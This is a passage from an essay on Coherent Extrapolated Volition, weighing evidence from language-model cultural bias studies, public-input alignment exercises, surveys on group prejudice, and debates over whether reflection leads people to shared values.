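Each model gave only one answer per question, so the distance couldn't reach zero where a country's people disagreed. Prediction was the best method for three of the four models. It helped most with religion, gender roles and work, and least with democracy and trust in institutions. These models evidently contain some knowledge of other societies that doesn't show up in their default answers, and an AI extrapolating people's values would have to use it deliberately.

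*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared advice from three models with survey answers from ten countries. The models were given ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in those countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (favouring family and community) to 5 (favouring the individual). On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

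Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models had picked up an old stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded. That may be so, but Japan's survey answers were also the most individualist of the ten countries, so advice that was much the same everywhere would also have been less individualist than those answers.

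The exact size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain, because a rating of advice about marriage and a survey question about divorce measure different things. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested twenty models and found that their cultural value scores could shift by more than 20 percent of the scale when the question framing changed. The order of the models stayed fairly stable, so comparisons between models or between countries are safer than any single score.

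### How missing data can look like agreement

For CEV, the most important recent finding may be that language models underestimate how much people differ. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable 15 kinds of behaviour were in each of 10 situations. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict the average rating in every society.

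The models predicted differences between societies that were only 43 to 49 percent as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The models did fairly well on kissing and flirting but badly on ordinary things such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about differences in kissing and flirting. None of the four models captured the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

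When the researchers did not name a society, the ratings closely resembled those the same model gave for the United States. They were less close to Americans' actual answers. So the default was a picture of America the model had learned from text.

Individuals' views can be lost in the same way. The title of *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) states its finding about models standing in for people who took the European Social Survey. An AI that worked like this would attribute the neighbours' opinions to an atheist in a very religious country. The paper on calibrated personas also found that a model's simulated respondents vary much less than real ones.

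CEV is supposed to act only on strong agreement. If its picture of humanity shows only half the differences between societies and omits most of the dissenters within them, it will find agreement that doesn't exist and act when it should have waited. Yudkowsky's measure of spread is meant to prevent this by making the AI hold back when its predictions about someone are uncertain. But that works only if the AI's uncertainty reflects how little information it has about the people it is missing, and these models' mistakes look like ordinary, confident estimates.

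A superintelligence might not make such mistakes. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to bring it out, and a much better system could detect the gaps and collect more evidence. The results are mainly a warning about an AI that starts from existing records. The obvious remedy is to ask the people missing from those records.

### Asking people directly

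In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online deliberation platform. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers kept the statements that had enough support in both.

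About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched ideas in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartial information and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions Anthropic tested, such as disability and physical appearance.

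On the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, however, both models' answers were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. The public had rewritten the principles, but both models had learned from the same text, and the organisers trained them on the same practice questions. Changing the stated principles may do little to change the values a model learns from the rest of its data.

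The exercise included only Americans who had recently both talked and read about generative AI, because pilot runs without this screening had produced confused and off-topic statements. The organisers also had to remove duplicates, merge similar ideas and reword the results as training principles, and they describe many of these steps as subjective.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covered a wider range of people, with 1,500 participants who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects or their own values, and rated the replies. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see who liked what, not just an average. But all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and only the British and American samples matched the national census.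 PRISM didn't change any models, but researchers can use its data to do so.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that year of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, which compared their views with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of several difficult requests without reading the Model Spec, and one of OpenAI's models ranked the same replies by applying it. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its researchers proposed based on the answers, postponed others and rejected the rest.

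The 80 percent figure is encouraging, but OpenAI points out that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the document. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI also chose the requests in advance and didn't ask participants afterward whether its proposed changes were what they had meant.

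A much larger study shows that sample size alone doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to speak to people in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week. It included almost as many people as the World Values Survey data that Atari and colleagues used, from more than twice as many places. But all of Anthropic's participants already used Claude, its chatbot, and had chosen to take part, which excluded anyone who had never been online.

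### Reweighting a skewed sample

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to people from groups it underrepresents. Suppose we ask a panel of 1,000 people whether adults should follow their parents' wishes when choosing a career. The numbers in the table are invented. Each person's weight is their group's share of the world's population divided by its share of the panel.

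| Group | Share of world | People in panel | Say yes | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Western countries | 12% | 700 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Other countries, online | 58% | 280 | 60% | 2.07 |
| Other countries, offline | 30% | 20 | 80% | 15 |

Without weights, 324 of the 1,000 people say yes, so humanity seems to reject the idea by about two to one. With weights, 61.2 percent are in favour (0.12 × 20 + 0.58 × 60 + 0.30 × 80). The two results differ because most of the panel is Western.

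The correction makes the estimate less reliable, because twenty people now represent nearly a third of the world. If one of them had answered differently, the global result would have moved by 1.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about six points, compared with about three for a random sample of 1,000.

If the panel had included nobody from the offline group, which makes up 30 percent of humanity, weighting could not have corrected the omission, because there would have been no offline responses to weight. Weighting the other two groups to fill the gap gives 53.1 percent in favour, about eight points lower than with the offline group included. Without the offline group's responses, the true figure could be anywhere from 37 to 67 percent, depending on what its members think.

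The builders might guess what people missing from the data want. One commenter on Miller's post imagines that an AI correctly calculates humanity's extrapolated volition, but somebody at Google decides the result looks too Western and overrides it with their own idea of what non-Western people want. This would give a few employees a great deal of influence without giving any to the missing people.

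Weighting also works only if the people in the panel resemble the rest of their group. The twenty offline people may not. Researchers probably found them because they lived near a city or spoke a widely used language. Anthropic tried to match its American panel to the population by age, gender, income and region, but it had also screened for people who talked and read about AI, so weighting by age or income can't make up for the missing views of those who didn't.

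Asking the wrong questions causes an error that weighting can't correct. In the invented survey, some of the people who said yes might really want the whole family to decide together, an answer the survey didn't offer. Doubling their weight would count their yes twice and still not record that preference.

People's choices between AI replies can also hide their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the replies are usually too alike for these choices to reveal some of the main ways values differ around the world. If all four replies to a question about an unhappy marriage tell the user to put their own happiness first, a person who thinks duty comes first can only pick the least bad one. The researchers instead had models produce deliberately different replies, and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

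Letting people add their own answers helps somewhat. In a follow-up to its 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria for a good reply and allowed them to write others. But it didn't show the new criteria to anyone else, so each one got a single rating, from its author. A widely shared concern could have appeared only once, with no way to tell how common it was.

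## Whether group loyalty and hostility would survive extrapolation

Even with perfect evidence of what everyone values, the AI would find that many people put their own group first and some want other groups to suffer. CEV is supposed to act on what these people would want after extrapolation, so the danger depends on how much of their loyalty and hostility would survive it.

### Goetz's objection

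Phil Goetz, a LessWrong contributor, thinks most group loyalty and hostility would survive extrapolation. He argued in 2012 that most people alive believe women should not have full rights and homosexuals should be killed or at least severely persecuted. In his view, more information would not change these beliefs because they express values, which facts can't refute. He thinks people oppose gay marriage because they value a world in which gay people can't marry, not because they have worked out its long-run effects and found them bad.

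One reader shared the worry and expected CEV to include a wish to see many of the reader's friends dead. The usual reply is that much hostility rests on false beliefs. For example, many opponents of homosexuality think that a god forbids it, and if there is no such god, they would lose that reason once they "knew more". This is probably true of some people. But hostility can outlast the belief that once supported it, and it is common even in places where religious practice is weak. Few Russians go to church regularly, yet when the Pew Research Center surveyed them in 2019, only 14 percent said that society should accept homosexuality.

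Goetz's line between values and mistakes may also be less sharp than he thinks. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, uses punishment as an example. Game theory can explain why punishing cheats helps a group cooperate, but ordinary people, children and chimpanzees don't know the theory. People instead feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which also leads them to punish cheats. Taken too far, this feeling becomes the idea that vengeance matters more than anything else. The desire for revenge is then a value that began as a rule of thumb, and someone who learned the rule's purpose might relax it or might still want revenge. Hostility to outsiders could have a similar history, in which case more knowledge would remove it in some people but not in others.

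### What people say about gay people and women

Goetz's claim about the majority is too strong. Pew's 2019 survey covered 38,426 people in 34 countries. In the median country, 52 percent said society should accept homosexuality and 38 percent said it should not. Acceptance ranged from 94 percent in Sweden to 7 percent in Nigeria. People who say no don't necessarily want anyone jailed or killed. Still, about a third of the world's countries make gay sex a crime, and a few allow the death penalty for it. The survey left out China, and a median counts small countries as much as large ones, so the result gives only a rough idea of what humanity as a whole would say.

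On women, the same survey found that 94 percent of people in the median country thought it important for women to have the same rights as men. But in the median country, about 40 percent thought men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. The United Nations Development Programme's 2023 index of gender norms, which draws on surveys covering 85 percent of the world's population, found that nearly half of people think men make better political leaders and a quarter think a man can be justified in beating his wife. So most people reject Goetz's version of their views when asked, but very large minorities accept parts of it.

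These views can also change quickly. In India, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 15 percent in 2014 to 37 percent in 2019. In South Korea, 79 percent of people under 30 were accepting, compared with 23 percent of those 50 and over. Such attitudes don't seem to be fixed, but this doesn't show that people were correcting a mistake. Fashion, television or a change in the law may have influenced them, and the same influences could reverse the change.

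An experiment in Saudi Arabia comes closer to showing a mistake. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. In private, 87 percent said yes, but most of them underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told half the men the true figure. In that half, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent in the other half. Part of the apparent opposition to women working was therefore a misunderstanding of what other men thought, which knowing more would remove. Most of the men didn't sign their wives up even after learning the true figure, so there were evidently other obstacles.

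### The biological onion

*Troubles with CEV Part1*, a LessWrong essay, raises a different fear, that extrapolation might remove too much. It compares a person's volition to an onion with layers of belief and expectation. CEV strips away the layers on which people disagree. If people agree on nothing until only biology remains, the AI might be left with "Eat Survive Reproduce", and the future would be evolution all over again. The essay calls this being "Defeated by Evolution", and suggests that Yudkowsky, al-Qaeda's terrorists and the essay's own author have little in common beyond those three drives.

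A commenter replied that terrorists are often poor and illiterate people who fell for propaganda, and would choose differently if they knew more. Someone else called this completely wrong and pointed out that Osama bin Laden was a multimillionaire. The evidence supports the second commenter. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková studied 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died, mostly in the 1980s, and found that 47 percent had at least secondary schooling, compared with 38 percent of Lebanese people of similar age. A well-educated man can still be wrong about what God wants or what a bomb will achieve, so he might choose differently if he "knew more", but he would need to know more than school had taught him.

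The onion objection also assumes that the AI would keep peeling until it found agreement. Yudkowsky would permit only a very limited search. The AI could vary how far it extrapolates and try two different orders of working, and if neither gave a coherent answer, it would have to conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in particular. A disagreement between Yudkowsky and al-Qaeda about how to live would then remain unresolved. Forced agreement is a real danger only if the builders want an answer so much that they let the AI keep searching.

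### Shared morals in sixty societies

People also appear to share much more than basic drives. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent every region of the world. The seven are helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of these behaviours as good or bad.

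This gave 962 observations, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed he wasn't afraid of the others. But seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good. Alfano, Cheong and Curry later used software to extend the analysis to 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most of them.

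Fairness and reciprocity are much richer values than eating and reproducing, which should reassure anyone who worries that extrapolation would leave only those basic drives. But group loyalty is also on the list, so the findings are less reassuring about tribal values. The researchers defined helping one's group to include favouring its members, siding with it in disputes and going to war to defend it. They counted revenge as part of reciprocity, and their definition of respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least". An AI that looked for what all human moralities have in common would find loyalty to one's own people among the central values.

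Curry and colleagues also cite older cross-cultural data on how far this loyalty extends. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures, but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84. Vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38.

The main result is probably slightly overstated. The coders counted a passing mention of "family loyalty" as evidence that people thought it good, and their initial agreement about group loyalty was only moderate. They found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, because the accounts often didn't cover the rest. The study also shows only that people praise loyalty, and someone can think it good to stand by his neighbours without thinking that strangers deserve to suffer.

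According to the theory behind the study, people condemn cooperation only when it damages some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. If so, extrapolation might widen people's loyalties, because someone who saw that all of humanity could gain by cooperating might come to see narrow patriotism much as they now see loyalty among thieves. The records don't settle whether people judge this way. In the 18 other cases where two of the seven values clashed, half of them between family and group, the accounts described a conflict without treating either side as simply wrong.

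### Loyalty without hostility

People will favour their own group even when it means almost nothing. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues randomly assigned schoolboys in Bristol to two groups, but told them the groups were based on how they had guessed the number of dots on a screen or whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could give nothing to himself. The boys tended to favour their own group, and would even accept less money for it to keep it ahead of the other. In one set of choices, the options ranged from 19 points for a boy's own group and 25 for the other to 7 for his own and 1 for the other. The wish to be ahead shifted the boys' choices towards the second.

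If a shared taste for Klee is enough to produce favouritism, we shouldn't expect knowledge alone to abolish it. Someone who learns that his nation's founding myths are false still belongs to that nation and may still favour it. The effect is fairly small, though. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined 212 results in 2014 and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. The difference was 0.42 when the players' payoffs depended on one another, but only 0.19 when one person simply gave money away. Some of what looks like loyalty may therefore be a belief that members of one's own group will return the favour, and that belief could be wrong.

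People can also favour their own group without being hostile to others. In 2008 Nir Halevy and colleagues had people play a game in which two groups of three competed. Each player could keep their money or put it in one of two pools. Both pools helped the player's group equally, but one also hurt the other group. Among players who contributed, the overwhelming choice was the pool that did no harm. In real conflicts, people often have no such choice, because land or power that one side gains is lost to the other. People whose values were extrapolated in a richer and safer world might have plenty of group loyalty and little wish to hurt anyone.

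Extrapolation would probably still show that people care less about outsiders. Researchers measure how far concern extends by asking people to place relatives, foreigners, animals and others in rings around themselves, with those they feel most obliged to help in the closest ring and those they feel no obligation towards in the farthest. People typically put their family near the centre, and many put strangers, enemies or animals far out. A 2022 study of 7,947 people in 36 countries found narrower concern among people who trusted others less, thought society was breaking down, or saw more economic inequality around them. These are correlations, but they suggest that people narrow their concern partly in response to their circumstances, which they may also be misjudging.

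### Whether knowing more weakens hostility

People often have false beliefs about their opponents. Researchers repeated an experiment in 26 countries, with more than 10,000 participants, and found that people generally overestimate how badly the other political side thinks of them. When participants were told what the other side had actually said, they attributed bad motives to it less often. CEV would supply this sort of knowledge about every group at once.

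People also learn about outsiders by living alongside them. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslims. Players on the mixed teams were later more likely to train with Muslims and to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. But they were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul or go to a mixed social event. They had learned to like Muslim footballers without changing much towards Muslims in general. Extrapolating people as if they "had grown up farther together" might change attitudes more, since it covers decades of contact rather than one season, but the result would depend heavily on which people the AI modelled as growing up together.

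In surveys, educated people tend to be more tolerant, and there is some evidence that education is a cause. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall studied reforms in five western European countries that made pupils stay at school longer. People who had an extra year of secondary school because of the reforms were considerably less likely to oppose immigration decades later. But Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin followed young people in Switzerland over several years and found that their attitudes towards immigrants changed little as they completed more education. Those who went further had mostly been more tolerant to begin with. Schooling also changes a person's job, income and friends, so even in the first study it is hard to say how much of the effect came from knowing more.

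### Whether thinking better weakens it

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that reasoning tends to widen concern. People who have to justify themselves to their own group must give reasons that don't depend on who they are, and sooner or later they will notice that these reasons apply to outsiders too. A randomised experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Singer gives this some support. They assigned 1,332 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. Meat also fell from 52 to 45 percent of the first group's campus food purchases, while it stayed at 52 percent of the second group's. However, the students had read an article arguing against eating meat, and a clever article defending it might have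 moved them the other way.

The best-known evidence against Singer's view comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who published an experiment on "motivated numeracy" in 2013. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the results came from a test of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
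| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants didn't see the last column. Patients did better without the cream, though at a glance it seems to work because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. In another version, the same figures described whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns, and people were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. This made a difference of 25 percentage points among those who were less good with numbers and 45 among those who were better. The people who were better with numbers seemed to check the arithmetic mainly when they disliked their first impression.

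If this is how intelligence works, the "thought faster" clause could make things worse by making partisans better at defending what they already believe. But the finding is shaky. Kahan and Ellen Peters reported in 2017 that they had reproduced it. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Some of the apparent bias may also be ordinary caution, since a person who already has good reason to think gun bans work should be suspicious of a table that shows the opposite.

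Even the original result concerns people who are biased about a fact. In an extrapolation the AI would supply the facts, so a partisan would know for certain what the gun ban did and could not get it wrong by skipping the arithmetic. More intelligent people could still protect a prejudice in other ways, such as by finding new reasons for it when the old ones fail. So the experiment is a better argument against giving people more intelligence without more knowledge than against CEV, which would give them both.

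### The wish to be better, and the 20 percent

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" is supposed to deal with hostility that would remain after people learned the facts. Yudkowsky thinks the wish to be better probably exists in every culture, though he describes his reasons as intuition and calls them "worthless reasoning".

A 1991 study by the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues gives some evidence about who has such a wish. They asked American students how they would react to gay men in various situations, and how they thought they should react. Many of the less prejudiced students expected to react worse than they thought they should, and felt guilty about it. The more prejudiced students had laxer standards, and felt uncomfortable but not especially guilty when they fell short of them. Yudkowsky's clause would help the first group become what they already wanted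 to be, but it would do much less for the second, who are like a Fred who thinks it right to hate Steve.

Yudkowsky worried about a case in which only 20 percent of humanity cares about being nice or would come to care after extrapolation. He points out that 20 percent would be enough to explain history's famous acts of kindness, since people like to remember those and pass them on. The other 80 percent might allow the torture of created minds and also vote to make sure that the 20 percent grew up selfish too. He relies on a later check to catch such a result.

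Experiments with money suggest that 20 percent is too pessimistic, at least about small kindnesses. In the dictator game, one person gets some money and can give any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such studies in 2011 and found that people gave away 28 percent of the money on average, and that 36 percent of people gave nothing. Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 51 percent of the time when the wallet had money in it and about 40 percent when it was empty, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply selfish.

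Someone who gives a stranger two dollars may still not care what happens to a simulated mind that nobody will ever meet. The victims in the worst cases Yudkowsky describes are invisible and unfamiliar, and people tend to care less about such victims. The experiments make it unlikely that 80 percent of people are indifferent to everyone, but a majority could still be indifferent to some particular group.

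### Loyalty as an accident of evolution

Another argument for discounting tribal values is that people have them for bad reasons. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what such arguments would mean for AI. They start from a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Suppose natural selection gave people a preference for their own group because it helped their ancestors survive, whether or not outsiders really matter less. That preference may then be unjustified in the same way.

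According to Dale and Saad, this could affect a procedure like CEV by changing which extrapolations are coherent or which preferences are rational. It could even disqualify people whose preferences turned out to be thoroughly shaped by discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. The argument can also widen the group whose values are extrapolated. If people are biased against digital minds only because their ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with any, there may be no good reason to leave those minds out.

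It is hard to know where this argument should stop, because evolution also gave people their love for their children and probably their sense of fairness. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. The most ambitious version of the argument would leave people with no reliable values. Dale and Saad therefore think an AI should err toward changing its values too little in response to such arguments, because people can correct that mistake later, whereas changing them too much could be catastrophic.

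A fairly natural approach under CEV is to tell the extrapolated people where their feelings came from and see which ones they keep. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her children is unlikely to love them any less. Someone who learns that he dislikes foreigners because his ancestors competed with neighboring groups might well be embarrassed by the dislike. But he might not be, and then its origin gives the AI no grounds for removing it, unless the builders decide that such origins count as grounds. Excluding him from the extrapolation base would be another character test for inclusion, this time based on evolutionary explanations of people's feelings.

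### Morality as a status game

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, argues that morality is "in large part a status game", meaning that people adopt and defend values partly to gain standing among those around them. Hardly anyone admits this, because admitting it lowers one's standing, so discussions of how to improve people's values tend to leave it out. He thinks this may be impossible to fix, whatever progress people make in technology or philosophy.

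If he is right, some hostility is a performance. A man may denounce outsiders because his friends respect him for it, and with different friends he might say the opposite. The Saudi husbands fit this quite well, since they hid a tolerant opinion from an audience that mostly shared it. Such values should be easy to change, but they would change with the audience, not the evidence. Extrapolating people as if they "had grown up farther together" would give them an audience throughout. The simulated people could spend decades competing to look pure, brave or enlightened, and end up with values that none of them would have chosen alone.

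Critics fairly complain that people who explain behaviour by status seldom define it and can use it to explain anything after the fact. The wish for status could explain both defending a minority and attacking it. People also value respect, and wanting it need not hurt anybody. In a society with many clubs and hobbies, many people can be admired by those they care about. Goetz distinguishes values that everyone can satisfy together, such as physical comfort, from those that only some can satisfy at others' expense, such as being the alpha male. Extrapolated people might still want to be admired but no longer need anybody beneath them.

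Wei Dai also thinks the vast majority of people lack both the raw ability and a good enough philosophical tradition to improve their values by reflecting on them. The AI could supply the ability, since people in the extrapolation think faster and better. Supplying the tradition without favouring somebody's philosophy would be much harder, and people who start from different traditions may never reach the same values.

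### Whether love adds up and hatred cancels

Yudkowsky's most original reply is that hatred might not prevail even if it survives in every individual. He notes that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan, so their wishes conflict. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the light in a laser.

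The table uses invented head counts to show when this works. Each row has 100 people, and the AI considers a proposal to harm one group or, in the last row, to help it. People oppose harm to their own group.

| Feelings among the 100 people | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50 hate each other | 50 | 50 |
| A group of 85 and a group of 15 hate each other | 85 | 15 |
| Ten groups of 10, each hating one neighbour | 10 | 10 |
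| 95 people dislike the other 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Everyone wishes everyone well | 100 | 0 |

Hatred cancels perfectly in the first row. Northern Ireland is roughly like this, since people from Catholic and Protestant backgrounds are now almost equal in number there. The second row has about the proportions of India and Pakistan. If those two countries were the whole world, their hatreds would not cancel at all. Pakistan is protected because most of humanity lives in neither country and does not want it destroyed. The third row is similar, with 80 bystanders who would probably side with the victims if they had to choose.

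In the fourth row, nothing cancels out. The 5 may hate the 95 just as much in return, but there are too few of them to matter unless the AI weights strong feelings heavily. Many real minorities are in this situation, which is the one Goetz describes.

Such dislikes add up across the world only if they have the same target. Suppose there are 20 towns of 100 people, each with 95 who dislike the other 5. If every town has a different minority, such as a local sect, any one minority has 95 enemies out of 2,000 people, and the other 1,900 have probably never heard of it. If the minority in every town is gay people, they have 1,900 enemies out of 2,000. A prejudice that people everywhere hold against the same sort of person adds up just as love does in Yudkowsky's comparison.

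People who love humanity can also want incompatible things for it. A missionary may love everyone and therefore want everyone to join his church. The plans of a thousand such missionaries from rival churches would cancel out. Their wishes would reinforce one another only on things they all consider kind, such as curing diseases.

If the AI would act only with at least 90 percent support, extrapolation would have to change the minds of only six of the 95 to keep the AI from harming the 5, because 89 would then be in favour. For the AI to defend the 5 under the same rule, 85 of the 95 would have to change sides. Pew found a split on homosexuality of 52 percent to 38 in the median country, which is far short of 90 percent in either direction. An AI that extrapolated people only a little way from those answers would probably not persecute gay people, but it might not stop a government that was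 already doing so.

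## Whether reflection leads people to the same values

Extrapolating people's values a long way might lead them to agree about how to treat outsiders, or it might make them disagree more. Even one person's reflection may not have a single end point, because someone who hears the same arguments in a different order might finish with different values. If it does have one, the person might be appalled by it today. People who each reach a settled view may still disagree with one another, which would leave CEV with little to act on.

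Yudkowsky was hopeful, but not certain, that reflection would lead people to the same values. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he describes what a person means by "right" as an enormous computation that nobody could write out in full. It includes both what the person values now and the arguments that would change their mind. On this account, two people arguing about morality are comparing rough guesses at what they would believe if they knew every fact and had a million years to think. He says those beliefs might be much closer together than their present ones, but they might not be.

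### The order of the arguments

Marcello, a commenter on the essay, doubted that extrapolation would give a coherent answer even for one person. Evolution left people with a jumble of values rather than a consistent system like arithmetic, so small differences early in a long reflection could have large effects later. The order in which a person heard the arguments, or their mood, could determine which ones they came to trust. People also settle some moral dilemmas by whichever feeling is stronger, and a cup of coffee might change which one that is. An AI that simulated the brain perfectly would then learn which feeling prevailed, but not whether it should have.

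Marcello asked what the AI should do if a person's reflection has more than one "basin of attraction". The term comes from the way rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same lake. A person with two basins could settle into either of two sets of values, and a person with none would never stop changing their mind.

Wei Dai shared the worry. He pointed out that most possible computations give answers that depend on the order of their inputs, and saw no reason to think human morality was an exception. He also imagined a hostile superintelligence crafting an argument that would convert someone to some morality and make them stop listening to objections. If it could convert someone else to a different morality in the same way, each person's final beliefs would depend on which argument they heard first.

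Yudkowsky replied that the AI should act only where coherence exists. Someone offered the wish not to be turned into paperclips as an example. Wei Dai answered that people have this wish only because they haven't yet heard the argument that would change their minds. He added that every moral argument so far was invented by humans, who aren't very inventive, yet there is already a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

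This seems too pessimistic, because the AI would have some guidance if 99 out of 100 possible orders of argument left people opposed to being turned into paperclips. Wei Dai accepts that the results might cluster like this, but thinks the cluster could be an accident with no moral importance, since evolution didn't prepare human minds to hear every possible argument. The values in the cluster could also be horrifying by present standards.

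More than a decade later, another commenter suggested simulating a thousand copies of one thoughtful AI researcher, who would live together comfortably and discuss what to do until a large majority agreed on a plan. Different runs would produce different plans, but the commenter would be fairly happy with one picked at random. This is a good reason to think that an uncertain result can still be worth having. But the commenter's confidence probably comes as much from the choice of researcher as from the process, since few people would feel the same about a thousand copies of a fanatic.

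### Two orders that end in different values

The order in which someone hears arguments could decide whether they end up with tribal values. In an invented example, Ana gives a foreigner's welfare 50 percent of the weight she gives a compatriot's, and she is about to hear two arguments. The luck argument is that where people are born is an accident, so foreigners should get 90 percent. The loyalty argument is that a nation survives only if its members put one another first, so foreigners should get 10 percent.

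When Ana takes an argument seriously, she moves halfway towards its conclusion. She dismisses any argument whose conclusion is more than 40 points from her current view.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, then loyalty | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Loyalty, then luck | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Once the luck argument has moved her to 70, the loyalty argument's conclusion is 60 points away and she won't consider it. If she hears the loyalty argument first, she rejects the luck argument instead. Going over both arguments again widens the gap, because she keeps accepting the one she already agrees with. She eventually approaches 90 if she heard the luck argument first, or 10 if she heard the loyalty argument first.

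Being more open-minded doesn't solve the problem. If Ana dismissed only conclusions more than 60 points from her current view, her view would keep moving toward the conclusion of each argument she heard. If she heard the arguments in turn, she would end up swinging between about 63 and 37 forever.

Suppose humanity consisted of eight billion people like the first Ana. An AI that gave them the arguments in random order would find them evenly split and leave the question alone. If it gave everyone the luck argument first, they would all agree on being generous to foreigners, whereas starting with the loyalty argument would lead them all to agree on putting the nation first. Either agreement would come from the order the builders chose, so agreement is good evidence of what people value only if it appears in many different orders.

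Stuart Armstrong (2013) argues similarly in *Mahatma Armstrong* that if reflection takes very many starting points to only a few end points, the outcome depends more on the process than on the values people started with. A commenter replied that good methods often have few acceptable results, however many starting points they allow. This is true of methods for solving equations, for example, but in that case we can check the solution.

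### Noticing the effect and correcting for it

The usual reply to Marcello is that the people in the extrapolation would know about order effects. Most people don't want their values to depend on who spoke first, so they would keep reflecting until their values were stable.

It isn't clear how to make this correction. Suppose Ana is at 70 and learns that the other order would have taken her to 30. She could take the average, but that is 50, where she started, so neither argument would have any effect. She could make herself more open-minded, but then she might never settle on a view. Or she could ask which argument is better, but her answer would depend on which one she had already accepted.

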